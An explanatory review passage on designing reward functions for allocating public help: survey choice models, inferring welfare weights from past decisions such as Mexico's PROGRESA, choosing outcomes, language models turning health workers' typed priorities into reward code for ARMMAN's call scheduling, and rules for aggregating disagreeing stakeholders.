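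The same confusion could affect the weekly health calls in India. Suppose a survey respondent compares two three-week records. In one, a mother listens for two weeks and then stops. In the other, she misses two weeks, gets a call and starts listening again. A respondent thinking about the weeks ahead may prefer the second record, even though it has fewer weeks of listening. An analyst who assumes the respondent was counting weeks of listening would infer a negative weight on listening, even though the respondent wants the mother to listen.

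Adding up rewards creates another problem when people can leave a programme at different times. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each week a family spends in a shelter. Adding 2 to every week's reward makes it +1, and a system that maximised the total would keep families in the shelter as long as possible. Yet comparisons between records of equal length would be the same under both rewards, because each record's total rises by the same amount. Knox and colleagues prove that this can happen under the model that adds up rewards but not under the regret model.

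Estimates of how much harm a wrong choice model does vary widely. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when rewards are learned from watching people act, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the reward. But the example used in the proof alters behaviour at exactly the points the analyst observes, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The paper also shows that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that irrational behaviour does less damage than a mistaken assumption about it. For example, an analyst who knows that someone is short-sighted can allow for it, but one who assumes that the person is far-sighted will infer the wrong reward.

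A survey team can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained participants to follow a particular choice model and, in a separate experiment, reworded the question. Training brought answers closer to the model, but the effect disappeared when participants had to apply the training to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording worked only for some models and settings.

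In these experiments, the researchers supplied the reward, so they could check whether people applied it correctly. Nobody knows the right reward for a kidney survey, so training people to add up weighted attributes might replace their values with the designer's. Clearer wording carries less of this risk because the designer can specify whether respondents should judge what has already happened to two patients or what is likely to happen next, without telling them how much either should count.

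## Learning the reward from past decisions and measured outcomes

Many organisations hold years of records about whom they helped and what happened afterwards. Analysts can use the decisions in these records to estimate the weights decision-makers seem to have applied. They can also use the outcomes to estimate which decisions did the most good. Neither approach needs a survey, but the first assumes that the past decisions were worth copying, and the second assumes that someone has chosen the right outcome to measure.

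### Working backwards from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which past decisions would have been the best available. Economists call a similar method revealed preference analysis, which US transplant officials have applied to lung allocation.

Suppose a bank's past lending decisions were right about repayment 80% of the time, and its approval rates for two groups differed by 2 percentage points. An analyst finds another rule that would have had 85% accuracy and a gap of 15 points. A bank that cared only about accuracy would have used that rule. If the bank's reward is accuracy minus g times the gap, its own decisions score 80 − 2g and the alternative scores 85 − 15g. The bank's decisions score higher only if g is more than 5/13, or about 0.38. A third rule, with 79% accuracy and no gap, scores 79, and the bank's decisions beat it only if g is less than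 0.5. Each further rule the analyst tries can narrow the range for g.

*Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) automated this search. The method starts with a random rule and finds the weights that best separate the expert's results from that rule's. It then works out the best rule under those weights, adds it to the list of alternatives and repeats. It stops when the latest rule's results are close to the expert's, which took fewer than 15 rounds in the paper's tests.

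The method also has to avoid judging the expert with hindsight. A lender doesn't know who will repay, but the analyst's records show who did. If the learned rule could use those outcomes, every bad loan would look like a deliberate choice. Blandin and Kash therefore required the rule to treat people with the same recorded attributes the same way, whatever their outcomes.

The tests used data about income and house prices, with groups defined by race. Four existing fairness algorithms served as the expert. The method gave statistical parity a prominent weight when the algorithm was designed for statistical parity, and gave equal opportunity a high weight when the algorithm was designed for that. The weights for the other two algorithms were harder to interpret, partly because the method had no single measure that matched their objectives.

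The researchers compared the method with a model that copied the expert's decisions. For three of the four experts, the learned reward produced fairness results closer to the expert's than the copying model did. It also did better when they learned weights from Massachusetts data and applied them in Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. They then applied weights learned from income data to house prices, where the copying model could not make predictions. The results were very similar to the expert's for the two expert algorithms whose aims the method measured directly, and reasonable for the other two.

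These results show that the method can recover a rule from an expert that follows one. Blandin and Kash suggest learning from a university admissions board known for its fairness, but they did not test the method on human decision-makers. People are less consistent than algorithms, as their answers to the repeated kidney questions showed, and members of an admissions board may also disagree with one another.

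### Favoured, or expected to gain more?

A programme that puts one group first may value that group more, or it may value everyone equally and expect that group to gain more. The decisions alone can't show which. If group P gains 10 from a place and group Q gains 5, putting P first is consistent with equal weights, and even with a weight on P of 0.6 times the weight on Q, because 0.6 × 10 is still more than 5.

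Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate the two explanations by measuring the gains. They assume that

value of helping a household = welfare weight × (value of its gains + a fixed value for receiving help)

The welfare weight depends on characteristics such as income and household size. The analyst first uses an experiment to estimate how much each kind of household gains, then finds the welfare weights and the values of the different gains that best explain the programme's ranking. The method treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the programme picks one household from the full list, then another from those left, and so on. Each choice follows an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

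They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they attended school or saw a doctor regularly. Officials ranked households by a poverty score and introduced the programme in stages, starting with 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and adding another 186 in 2000. This let researchers compare similar households with and without the money.

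The analysis covers 7,767 households that had both a child aged 5 or under and one aged 6 to 16. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced the number of days young children were ill. It had little effect on school attendance. Indigenous households gained the most, mainly in consumption.

The table converts the estimates into multipliers. A figure of 1.10 means that a household counts for 10% more than an otherwise similar one.

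| Characteristic | Weight if gains are ignored | Weight once gains are counted |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Head of household ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Head of household finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Most of the weights change little, but the weight for indigenous households falls from well above 1 to below 1. Their larger gains are enough to explain their priority in the ranking, although the ranking alone makes the programme look as if it strongly favoured them.

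It is less certain that the programme valued them *less* than other households. The 95% confidence interval for their weight is 0.80 to 0.96, assuming the model is right. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight rose above 1, though it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. The weight also rose slightly above 1 when they used only each household's eligibility, not its place in the ranking.

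In 2023 the researchers asked 429 Mexican residents how they would set priorities. The typical respondent gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others, and respondents valued children's health more than the programme appeared to. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' own summary, suggests that local groups could carry out similar audits, for example by examining a proposed vaccine allocation and taking the results to a public hearing.

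### Why the same records fit several rewards

In the four-applicant example, suppose the records show that a committee chose A and D. If closeness has a weight of 0.1, any weight on need from just above 0.50 to 0.90 would lead to that choice. Weights of 0.55 and 0.85 both explain the decision perfectly, but they might lead to different choices the following year. More decisions narrow the range, especially decisions between applicants who are nearly tied, but a committee may have made few of those. A reward of zero for everyone fits any set of decisions, because it makes every choice equally good.

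Adding gains to the model introduces a further ambiguity. If every characteristic that affects a household's gains could also affect how much the programme values that household, welfare weights alone could explain any pattern in the ranking. Björkegren and colleagues avoid this by assuming that some characteristics affect only the gains. One is the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, which helps predict the household's gains but which officials probably had no reason to favour. Researchers cannot prove this assumption from the ranking, and if it is wrong, they may confuse a preference for certain people with a preference for certain results.

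The weights also depend on which outcomes researchers measure. When Björkegren and colleagues left out consumption, the weights were close to those in the column that ignores gains, so the programme again appeared to favour indigenous households. Any unmeasured outcome, such as a family's long-term investments, counts as having no value.

Even correct weights may not match what officials intended. PROGRESA's designers built the score to identify poor households, before the experiment had measured who gained most. If they misjudged the gains, the implied weights reflect the effect of their policy but not their priorities. Showing officials the weights would let them decide whether to change the score.

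### How a learned reward repeats bias

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the decision-maker was trying to do the right thing and mostly succeeded. The Seattle dialysis committee judged patients partly by their economic status. A reward fitted to its decisions would probably give economic status a positive weight, and a system using that reward would apply the committee's prejudice to every new patient.

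Random mistakes by committee members tend to cancel out over many cases, so the learned reward can be more consistent than the people it came from. In some of Blandin and Kash's tests, the learned rule met the expert's fairness aim better than the expert did. But a bias that affects most decisions in the same direction doesn't cancel out, however many records there are, and Blandin and Kash acknowledge that their method may learn it.

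Leaving a sensitive attribute out of the model can hide bias in the policy. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy. If the analyst leaves out race, the policy may appear to favour a certain level of income, because income is correlated with race. They recommend including any characteristic that might be a source of bias.

An analyst who finds a weight on race can set it to zero before using the reward. This is safer than leaving race out of the estimation, because the other weights are less likely to have absorbed its effect. But changing weights won't correct a biased attribute.

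For these reasons, past decisions are more useful for understanding what an organisation has been doing than for deciding what it should do next. Stakeholders can look at the weights those decisions imply and say which ones they reject.

### Which outcome, and over what period?

Learning from outcomes avoids copying past decision-makers because the analyst studies what happened to people rather than why someone chose them. But a programme usually affects several outcomes, and the best recipients for improving one may not be the best for improving another. Björkegren and colleagues calculated what would have happened if PROGRESA had valued only one outcome, keeping the number of recipients and the estimated welfare weights the same.

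| What the programme values | Effect of a higher income on priority | School days missed per child each month | Sick days per young child each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual 1999 ranking | Lowers it | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Only consumption | Lowers it | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only school attendance | Raises it | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only young children's health | Raises it | 0.172 | 0.600 |

If policymakers had valued only consumption, indigenous households would have had much higher priority than they actually did. If they had valued only school attendance, smaller and richer households would have been favoured, even though PROGRESA existed to help the poor. All four rankings use the same experiment and families, so better data would not show which is right.

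How long an organisation tracks an outcome can matter just as much. Suppose job training is eventually worth 10 points to someone, but only a tenth of the benefit appears in the first month. Emergency cash is worth 6 points, and nine-tenths of its benefit appears in that time. After a month, the organisation would record 1 point for training and 5.4 for cash, so a system that learned from these results would stop offering the training.

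*Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (Almasi and Anahideh, 2025) presents an allocation method that allows for such delays. The method is a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying different choices and observing the results. For each type of help, a curve sets what share of the benefit should appear after one round, two rounds and so on. The method first divides the budget among racial groups. Within each group, it picks the people with the highest predicted benefit, after adding a bonus for those whose benefit is uncertain, since helping them provides more information. It also makes people wait before they can receive the same help again.

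The researchers ran simulations using two US datasets, one on students' financial aid and grades and one on job training and employment. The method came closer to the best possible total than seven other algorithms, especially when results were delayed. It also spread help more evenly. In the student-aid simulation with delays, its coverage ratios for four racial groups were between 0.96 and 1.02. A standard algorithm that ignored both groups and individual attributes had ratios of 0.33 for Black students and 1.42 for white students.

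But the researchers chose the delay curves, so the method did not have to learn them. The people running a real programme might not know whether training takes six months or three years to produce a benefit. The curves also place all of the benefit within a fixed period, so any benefit that appears after the programme ends is not counted. Someone has to choose the length of that period, and a short one favours help that works quickly.

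### Rewarding risk or rewarding gain

Suppose a city has one place in a programme to prevent homelessness and two applicants, X and Y.

| Applicant | Risk of homelessness without help | Risk with help | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Y | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

If the reward is for reaching people at high risk, as in the job-seeker example from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, X gets the place, but if it is for reducing homelessness, Y does. Giving 100 places to people like X would prevent about 5 cases of homelessness, while giving them to people like Y would prevent about 30.

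A city that maximises weighted reductions in homelessness would put X first only if it valued preventing X's homelessness more than six times as much as preventing Y's. An illness that would make living on the street far more dangerous for X could be a reason for such a weight. But an official who ranks people by risk may not realise that the ranking implies this weight.

X's small gain may also mean that the programme offers the wrong kind of help. Paying overdue rent might do little for someone who needs daily care, whereas supportive housing might do a great deal. A city that offers only one kind of help and ranks people by how much they gain from it could refuse people like X every year, so it should also check whether another kind would work for them.

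Gains are harder to estimate than risks because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. Suppose a city compares two groups of 100 people like X, one that got help and one that did not. Chance alone would typically shift the estimated gain by about 6 points, which is more than the true gain of 5. Groups of the same size would be enough to show clearly that help works for people like Y. A city with few records might therefore identify the people who gain a lot but be unable to rank the rest.

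### When the outcome is missing

An allocation system's decisions affect which outcomes it can observe. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A homelessness programme may learn what happened to people it turned away, but not what would have happened if it had helped them.

The records can then be badly misleading. If the city has always ranked people by risk, it will have helped those like X and refused those like Y. In its records, 75% of the people it helped will have become homeless, compared with 50% of those it refused. Help will seem to raise the risk by 25 percentage points, even though it lowers the risk for both groups.

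Analysts usually try to correct for this by comparing people with similar attributes. That works only if some similar people got help and others did not, and if the records include the information staff used to choose between them. When everyone above a strict cutoff gets help, there is nobody above it without help to compare them with. When caseworkers have discretion, some people above the cutoff may go without help, but perhaps because the caseworker knew something that is not in the database.

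A city can collect better evidence by allocating some places by lottery, for example among people whose scores are nearly equal. When there isn't enough money to start everywhere, introducing a programme in randomly chosen areas first, as Mexico did with PROGRESA, has the same benefit. About 14% of the households in the ranking were not eligible for PROGRESA, so the experiment did not measure their gains, and Björkegren and colleagues had to estimate them from the results for eligible households. The weights were similar when they used only eligible households, which suggests that relying on these estimates had little effect on the weights.

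Outcomes can also be missing because people lose contact with services. If a city counts a return to a shelter as failure, someone who moves away or starts sleeping in a car looks like a success. A system trained on those records would learn to favour people who are likely to drop out of the records.

### When records miss more for one group

Under-recording does the most damage when it affects groups differently, as it did when US hospitals used spending to measure illness. Suppose members of groups A and D each gain 10 points from a unit of help, but the records show 9 points for A and 6 for D, perhaps because people in D see doctors less often. A system that maximises the recorded gain will help everyone in A before anyone in D. Collecting more of the same records will make the estimate of 6 more precise but won't bring it closer to 10.

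A rule meant to help D can also overcorrect. If the system equalises the *recorded* gains of two groups of equal size, it will give D one and a half times as many units as A, because 1.5 × 6 = 9. D will then actually gain 15 points for every 10 that A gains. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, use a similar example to argue that designers should consider fair predictions and fair allocation together.

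They solve this by training the prediction model on three aims at once. The model should predict benefits accurately, its errors should be about the same size for each group, and the allocation based on its predictions should be nearly as fair as one based on perfect information. They measure an allocation's fairness with a formula that gives more weight to the groups and people who benefit least, with a parameter α controlling how much more.

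They tested this on records of 48,784 patients that Obermeyer and colleagues released, about 11% of them Black. The table shows results for their largest prediction model with α set to 2. Lower is better in every column.

| What the model was trained for | Shortfall in the fairness of the allocation | Difference in error between groups | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.139 | 21.2 | 118.9 |
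| Fair allocation only | 0.129 | 71.0 | 270.3 |
| All three aims, equally weighted | 0.130 | 25.3 | 126.8 |

Training for a fair allocation alone produced the fairest allocation but poor predictions, with much larger differences between groups. Training for all three aims kept nearly all of the improvement in the allocation and avoided most of the damage to the predictions. The benefit was greater for simpler models. Compared with training for accuracy alone, the best method cut the shortfall by about a third with a linear model and by about 7% with the largest model. The advantage in the allocation disappeared at lower values of α, which favour the worst-off less. An organisation with an accurate model and a mild preference for the worst-off may therefore gain little from the extra complexity.

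None of this corrects under-recording. Wang and Chen constructed the "true" benefit from each patient's number of chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs, rather than by comparing patients who received extra care with patients who did not. The method measures errors against that figure, so if the figure is too low for Black patients, a model can reproduce it exactly and appear perfectly fair. Revealing under-recording would require a separate measurement, like the blood tests in the original study.

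### What Indonesian villagers counted as poverty

Officials and the people they serve can disagree about an outcome even when the records are accurate. The World Bank estimated that a large cash transfer programme run by Indonesia's government missed 47% of the poor in 2005–06, and more than 2,000 village officials later refused to take part because of protests over the recipient lists. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the government to compare three ways of choosing recipients in 640 villages.

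In a randomly chosen third of the villages, the government used a formula that predicted each household's consumption from its assets and other characteristics. In another third, residents met and ranked every household in their neighbourhood from richest to poorest. The rest used a hybrid method, in which residents ranked the households and the government used the ranking to choose which ones to assess with the formula. Each selected household received about $3, slightly more than a day's wage.

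The researchers had surveyed households beforehand and counted a household as poor if it consumed less than $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. By this standard, the community meetings and the hybrid had error rates about 3 percentage points, or a tenth, higher than the formula's. But the meetings were at least as good at finding the very poorest. Simulations suggested that the choice of method would not significantly affect the poverty rate.

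Residents were more satisfied with the meetings than with the formula. Villages that used meetings had 60% fewer complaints, and their residents suggested fewer changes to the list.

Alatas and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in errors. To check whether local leaders favoured their friends and families, they invited only leaders to half of the meetings and everyone to the other half. The error rates were the same, and leaders' relatives were less likely to get money than under the formula, whatever their income. Tiredness did have an effect, which the researchers tested by randomising the order in which each meeting discussed households. Residents were more accurate than the formula at the start, but their accuracy fell as the meeting went on.

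Lack of information does not seem to be the main explanation. Residents' rankings helped predict their neighbours' consumption even after the researchers controlled for everything in the formula, so residents knew things that the formula missed. But they also considered how much a household was able to earn. For example, they tended to rank a widow's household as poorer than another household that consumed the same amount. Their rankings were also closer than the formula's to households' own assessments of how well off they were.

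With only $3 at stake, residents had little reason to lie or lobby, so the experiment is weaker evidence about larger payments. Indonesia has since used community targeting nationwide. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate experiment in which villages chose who would receive a benefit worth almost $1,000 over six years.

The extra 3 points count as errors only because the researchers defined poverty by consumption. If they had used households' own assessments, the formula would have looked like the less accurate method. More data on consumption can't show which definition is right, because residents already knew a good deal about their neighbours' consumption and thought other things mattered too. Choosing the outcome is a value judgement, like choosing a weight, so an organisation that asks stakeholders about the weights should also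 ask them about the outcome.

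## Having a language model write the reward from stated priorities

Health workers often know which mothers they want to reach but not how to express that as a formula. Researchers working with ARMMAN have tried letting them type a priority in ordinary words, which a language model then turns into code for the reward function. This is much quicker than a survey, but a short request can be interpreted in many ways.

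### Weekly calls as a restless bandit

SAHELI, ARMMAN's scheduling system, treats the weekly calls as a restless bandit problem, in which a planner has many separate cases but can intervene in only a fixed number of them each round. The cases are called restless because they change even when nobody intervenes. A mother's chance of being engaged next week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers would take too much computation, so SAHELI ranks them by the Whittle index.

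The default reward values an engaged week equally for every mother. Doubling that value for low-income mothers would double their indices and move them up the list.

Field evidence supports the default. Verma and colleagues describe a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers in which SAHELI's method reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by only 5%, which could have been due to chance. But the default can't favour a disadvantaged group, which ARMMAN may want to do when, for example, it enters a new region.

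### From a typed priority to a list of calls

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, introduced the method. One of their test requests was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The Decision-Language Model handles such a request in five steps:

1. A program sends the request to the language model with a list of recorded attributes, such as age group, income, schooling and who owns the phone.
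2. The language model writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
3. The program works out whom to call under each candidate and simulates the following weeks.
4. It lists the share of all engaged weeks that comes from each age group, income bracket and so on.
5. The language model picks the candidate whose results best fit the request and uses it as an example when writing the next pair.

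In one run for this request, the first candidate reward function favoured everyone over 30 and the second favoured only those over 40. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28% of engaged weeks under the first and 32% under the second, and the language model picked the second.

To test the method, the researchers wrote their own reward function for each of 16 requests and treated it as the correct answer. They ran simulations on samples of 48 mothers, using seven weeks of records from 7,668 mothers. They scaled the scores so that calling mothers at random scores 0 and their own function scores 1. The default reward averaged 0.57, the language model's first reward functions about 0.85 and its revised ones about 0.92. The improvement from revision was statistically significant for eight of the 16 requests.

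These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own interpretations of the requests. For "slightly focus on the oldest", the researchers' function gives 2.1 points for an engaged week if the mother is in the oldest group and 0.1 if she is not. This makes her engagement worth 21 times as much, which is more than a slight preference. One of the language model's answers gave 1.2 points and 1 point respectively, which seems closer to the request. The researchers also took "the oldest" to mean ages 51 to 60, when very few women are pregnant. A health worker who asks for older mothers may mean anyone over 35.

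Code can also score highly without using the right attributes. In one request, the language model had to infer which mothers might be hard to reach for technical reasons. The researchers' function favoured mothers who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. On average, only 6% of the attributes in the revised code matched those in the researchers' function, yet the code scored 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the language model may have found other attributes that correlate with the intended ones. These substitutes could fail in a region where the correlations are different.

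### A dashboard for health workers

*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard based on this method. A health worker types a priority and sees two sets of charts comparing the proposed reward with the default. One set shows which groups would get calls, and the other shows which groups would be engaged.

The original method was too slow for this because it trained a new calling policy for every candidate. The dashboard uses the Whittle index instead and reuses a mother's index whenever two candidates give her the same reward. Together these changes made it about five times faster. The demonstration simulated 12 weeks for 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week. The paper reports no trial with health workers, so it does not show whether they would understand the charts or change a request after seeing them.

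### How a request affects groups it doesn't mention

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) asked the Decision-Language Model to favour low-income mothers. In the simulation, engagement rose among low-income mothers but fell among highly educated ones, although education was not part of the request. Because the number of calls is fixed and income is correlated with education, giving more calls to low-income mothers leaves fewer for highly educated ones.

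The table gives an invented example with 200 mothers and 40 calls. The request raises the number of calls to low-income mothers from 20 to 35.

| Group | Mothers | Calls by default | Calls after the request | Calls if the split by schooling must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, less schooling | 80 | 16 | 28 | 24 |
| Low income, more schooling | 20 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Higher income, less schooling | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
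| Higher income, more schooling | 60 | 12 | 3 | 5 |

Mothers with more schooling get 16 calls by default and 10 after the request. A health worker might welcome this if less-educated mothers also need more help, or object if the programme has promised to serve both groups equally. But they may not notice the shift, because the dashboard's charts show it only if they check attributes they didn't ask about.

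### Separating the proposals from the choice

In the Decision-Language Model, the same language model writes candidate reward functions and chooses one. When a request named two groups, it sometimes chose a reward function even though another candidate would have served both groups better. In the Social Choice Language Model, an alternative from Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, a language model still writes the candidates (20 of them), but a separate program chooses among them.

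The program treats each part of a request as a separate goal. It simulates every candidate and scores it on each goal. It then picks a candidate using a rule the user has selected, such as the highest total score or the highest score on its lowest-scoring goal. Users can also add their own goals, such as keeping the distribution of engagement across education levels close to the default.

The test used records of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The table shows average results for 18 requests, each favouring one or two groups. When a request named two groups, the middle column gives the sum of their changes. The last column measures how far engagement shifted between levels of the attributes that the request didn't mention, so lower is better.

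| Method | Change in engagement for the requested groups | Unrequested shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.8% | 0.30 |
| Decision-Language Model, with a request to limit shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model | +13.1% | 0.32 |
| Social Choice Language Model, with limiting shifts as a goal | +15.4% | 0.10 |

Telling the Decision-Language Model to limit shifts barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit to the requested groups. Separating the choice of reward from the proposals didn't reduce shifts by itself either. Shifts fell by about two-thirds only when limiting them was one of the goals the program scored. That reduction requires someone to add the goal and the records to include the relevant attribute. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, so the program couldn't detect a shift between castes.

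Limiting shifts can also have a perverse effect. In the last column of the invented example, the split by schooling stays at 24 calls to 16 while low-income mothers still get 35 calls. To do this, the system has to call 11 of the 20 low-income mothers with more schooling (55%) but only 24 of the 80 with less schooling (30%). The default split reflects only where calls raise engagement most, so it is not necessarily fair.

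The new method also did better when a request named two groups. Compared with the default, whichever group did worse lost 5.3% of its engagement on average under the Decision-Language Model, but gained 2.2% under the Social Choice Language Model with the highest-total rule. These figures cover only the most extreme level of each attribute, such as the lowest income bracket. When the researchers counted the three lowest or highest levels instead, the two groups' combined change under the new method fell from a gain of 21.5% to a loss of 3.4%, compared with a loss of 8.7% under the Decision-Language Model. A request to help low-income mothers could therefore leave many of them with less help if the code favours only the very poorest.

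### Adding a bonus to the existing reward

A reward written from scratch can lose what the existing reward does well. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) keeps the existing reward and has a language model write only a bonus for each call to a mother from a favoured group. After each round, the program gives the language model a written summary of how total reward and the group's share of calls have changed, and the model adjusts the bonus.

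The researchers tested VORTEX on 800 invented mothers, half of them with low incomes, with 400 calls to allocate each round. Low-income mothers received 22% of the calls under the existing reward and 75% after a request to favour them. This is a large change, given that the paper's example of such a request was to "slightly prefer" these mothers, and it exceeds the 50% target in the published instructions to the language model. Over five rounds, VORTEX kept the total reward fairly steady, whereas the Decision-Language Model's fluctuated and at one point dropped sharply.

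Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a reward function that no alternative could improve on in both total reward and fit with the request. The proof assumes, among other things, that the written feedback generally steers the language model in the right direction. A published log gives some reason to doubt this assumption. In a run that favoured older mothers, their share of calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. The feedback included both a statement that the 50% target had been met and a recommendation for a larger bonus to reach 50%.

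The test also couldn't reproduce the side effect found in *Balancing Act*, because the invented population has 100 mothers for each combination of income, education and age, which makes these attributes uncorrelated. The bonus rewards the call itself rather than the mother's engagement, so it can favour calling someone whom a call won't help.

### Whose preferences enter the reward

In these tests, researchers wrote the requests that health workers would make in practice. Behari and colleagues checked the requests with ARMMAN, but all of them were in English, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing in Indian languages. The reward can also use only the listed attributes. Behari and colleagues left out pregnancy history, although ARMMAN had recorded it, so there would have been no matching attribute for a request to favour women who had had a difficult pregnancy.

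The language model then has to interpret the request and write correct code. In an example from the appendix to *Balancing Act*, the request is to focus on young mothers, but the code rewards attribute 7, which is six to nine years of completed schooling on the accompanying list. Attribute 7 was ages 10 to 20 on the list that Behari and colleagues used, so this may be a copying error. One wrong number changes who gets the calls, and a health worker reading the code would be unlikely to notice it.

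Newer language models would probably make fewer coding errors, but only the health worker can say whether "older" means over 35 or over 50. The system could show the health worker two mothers whom these interpretations rank differently, such as a 38-year-old and a 25-year-old who would benefit slightly more from a call, and let the worker choose who should come first. A few such comparisons would also show how strong a "slight" preference is.

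The results also depend on the simulator's assumptions. In VORTEX's invented population, a call raises a disengaged mother's chance of being engaged the next week by the same amount whether her income is high or low, if age and education are the same. But high-income mothers are more likely to stay engaged afterwards without another call, which probably explains why they received 78% of the calls under the existing reward. This difference comes from numbers the researchers made up. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues used real records for what happens without a call, but generated the effects of calls from a formula because too few mothers had received a call.

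Errors in these assumptions can change the reward as well as the charts. If the simulator underestimates how much calls help low-income mothers, the simulated results will show little improvement for them, and the language model may then raise their weight more than the health worker wanted.

None of the four papers reports asking mothers what the priorities should be. The mothers had consented to ARMMAN collecting their data, and its ethics committee approved the research. Behari and colleagues intend their method only for extra calls, so every mother would still receive the automated messages and could still request a call herself. These safeguards limit the harm from a badly written reward but don't give mothers a say in which mothers get priority for the extra calls.

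### From simulation to field use

All results for rewards written by language models come from simulations. In their 2026 review of SAHELI, which ended in summer 2025, Verma and colleagues mention steering by language models among the research that grew out of the project but report no field use. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also used ARMMAN's data to test language models on writing reward functions, but a separate model, not health workers, scored the results.

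A more recent project with Ethiopia's health ministry does without a written reward. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, address the problem of which rural health posts to upgrade. A language model uses written advice from experts to propose how many upgrades each district should get, and a separate algorithm chooses the sites. The algorithm guarantees that the number of people within two hours' walk of a facility will be at least a fraction

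1 − e^(−αβ)

of the highest number possible. Planners set α and β between 0 and 1. If both are 1, the guarantee is 63%. If α is 0, there is no guarantee, and the language model has the most freedom to follow the advice. In the tests, raising α generally increased the number of people covered but made the plan fit the advice less well.

The researchers had one of Google's Gemini models, rather than Ethiopian officials, write the 20 sentences of advice used in these tests, including deliberate contradictions. The same model wrote the formula that scored how well each plan followed the advice, and a second Gemini model proposed the plans. The results therefore show that one language model can follow another's advice, but officials have yet to judge whether the plans reflect their priorities.

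## Combining stakeholders who disagree

Aggregation means combining the preferences of several people or groups into one reward function or one decision. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, describe three places to do it:

- Analysts can pool everyone's answers and fit one reward function, as Freedman and colleagues did with their kidney survey.
- They can fit a separate reward function for each person or group and average the weights.
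- They can keep the reward functions separate and let them vote on each decision.

Pooling stakeholders' answers discards the record of who gave which answer. Averaging produces a single reward vector that an organisation can publish. Voting preserves each person's priorities, but the organisation then can't use a short list of weights to explain why one applicant ranked above another.

### Three policies and five rules

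Suppose 100 people fall into three groups, and everyone in a group values three policies in the same way.

| Group | People | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Middle | 30 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Smallest | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The next table applies five rules to these values. Here u_i(x) is the value that person i places on policy x, and r_i(x) is the rank that person gives it, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). Each rule picks the policy with the highest score.

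| Rule | Formula | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | Σ u_i(x) over all people | **660** | 610 | 510 |
| Borda count | Σ (3 − r_i(x)) over all people | **120** | 100 | 80 |
| Nash product | Π u_i(x) over all people | 0 | **5.5** | 4.9 |
| Worst-off first | the lowest u_i(x) | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| Equal weight per group | Σ u(x), counting each group once | 12 | 14 | **17** |

For P, the sum is 60 × 10 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 0 = 660. The Nash product multiplies 100 values, so the table shows its 100th root to keep the figures readable.

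Every policy wins under at least one rule, although nobody's preferences change. The winner also depends on how groups are defined. If the Nash product counts each group once instead of each person, R wins with 4 × 7 × 6 = 168, against 42 for Q. Equal group weights make one person in the smallest group count as much as six in the largest, and a group that registered as two would double its influence.

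### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding utilities assumes that one point is worth the same to everyone. If the smallest group used a scale ten times as large and reported 0, 10 and 60, R would win with 1,050. Analysts can prevent this by rescaling everyone's values from 0 to 1, but that assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. Someone whose clinic might move by a mile would then count as much as someone who might lose a transplant.

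The Nash product avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying one group's values by ten multiplies every policy's product by the same factor. It treats equal percentage gains as equally important, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 5 to 10. Percentage gains depend on where zero is set, so zero needs a clear meaning, such as a person's situation without the programme. In the example, adding 10 to every value changes the winner from Q to P.

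Putting the worst-off first requires comparing how well off people are, but not how much they gain. It chooses R because the lowest value under R is 4, and it would still choose R if the largest group had 60 million people who were each 6 points worse off under R than under P.

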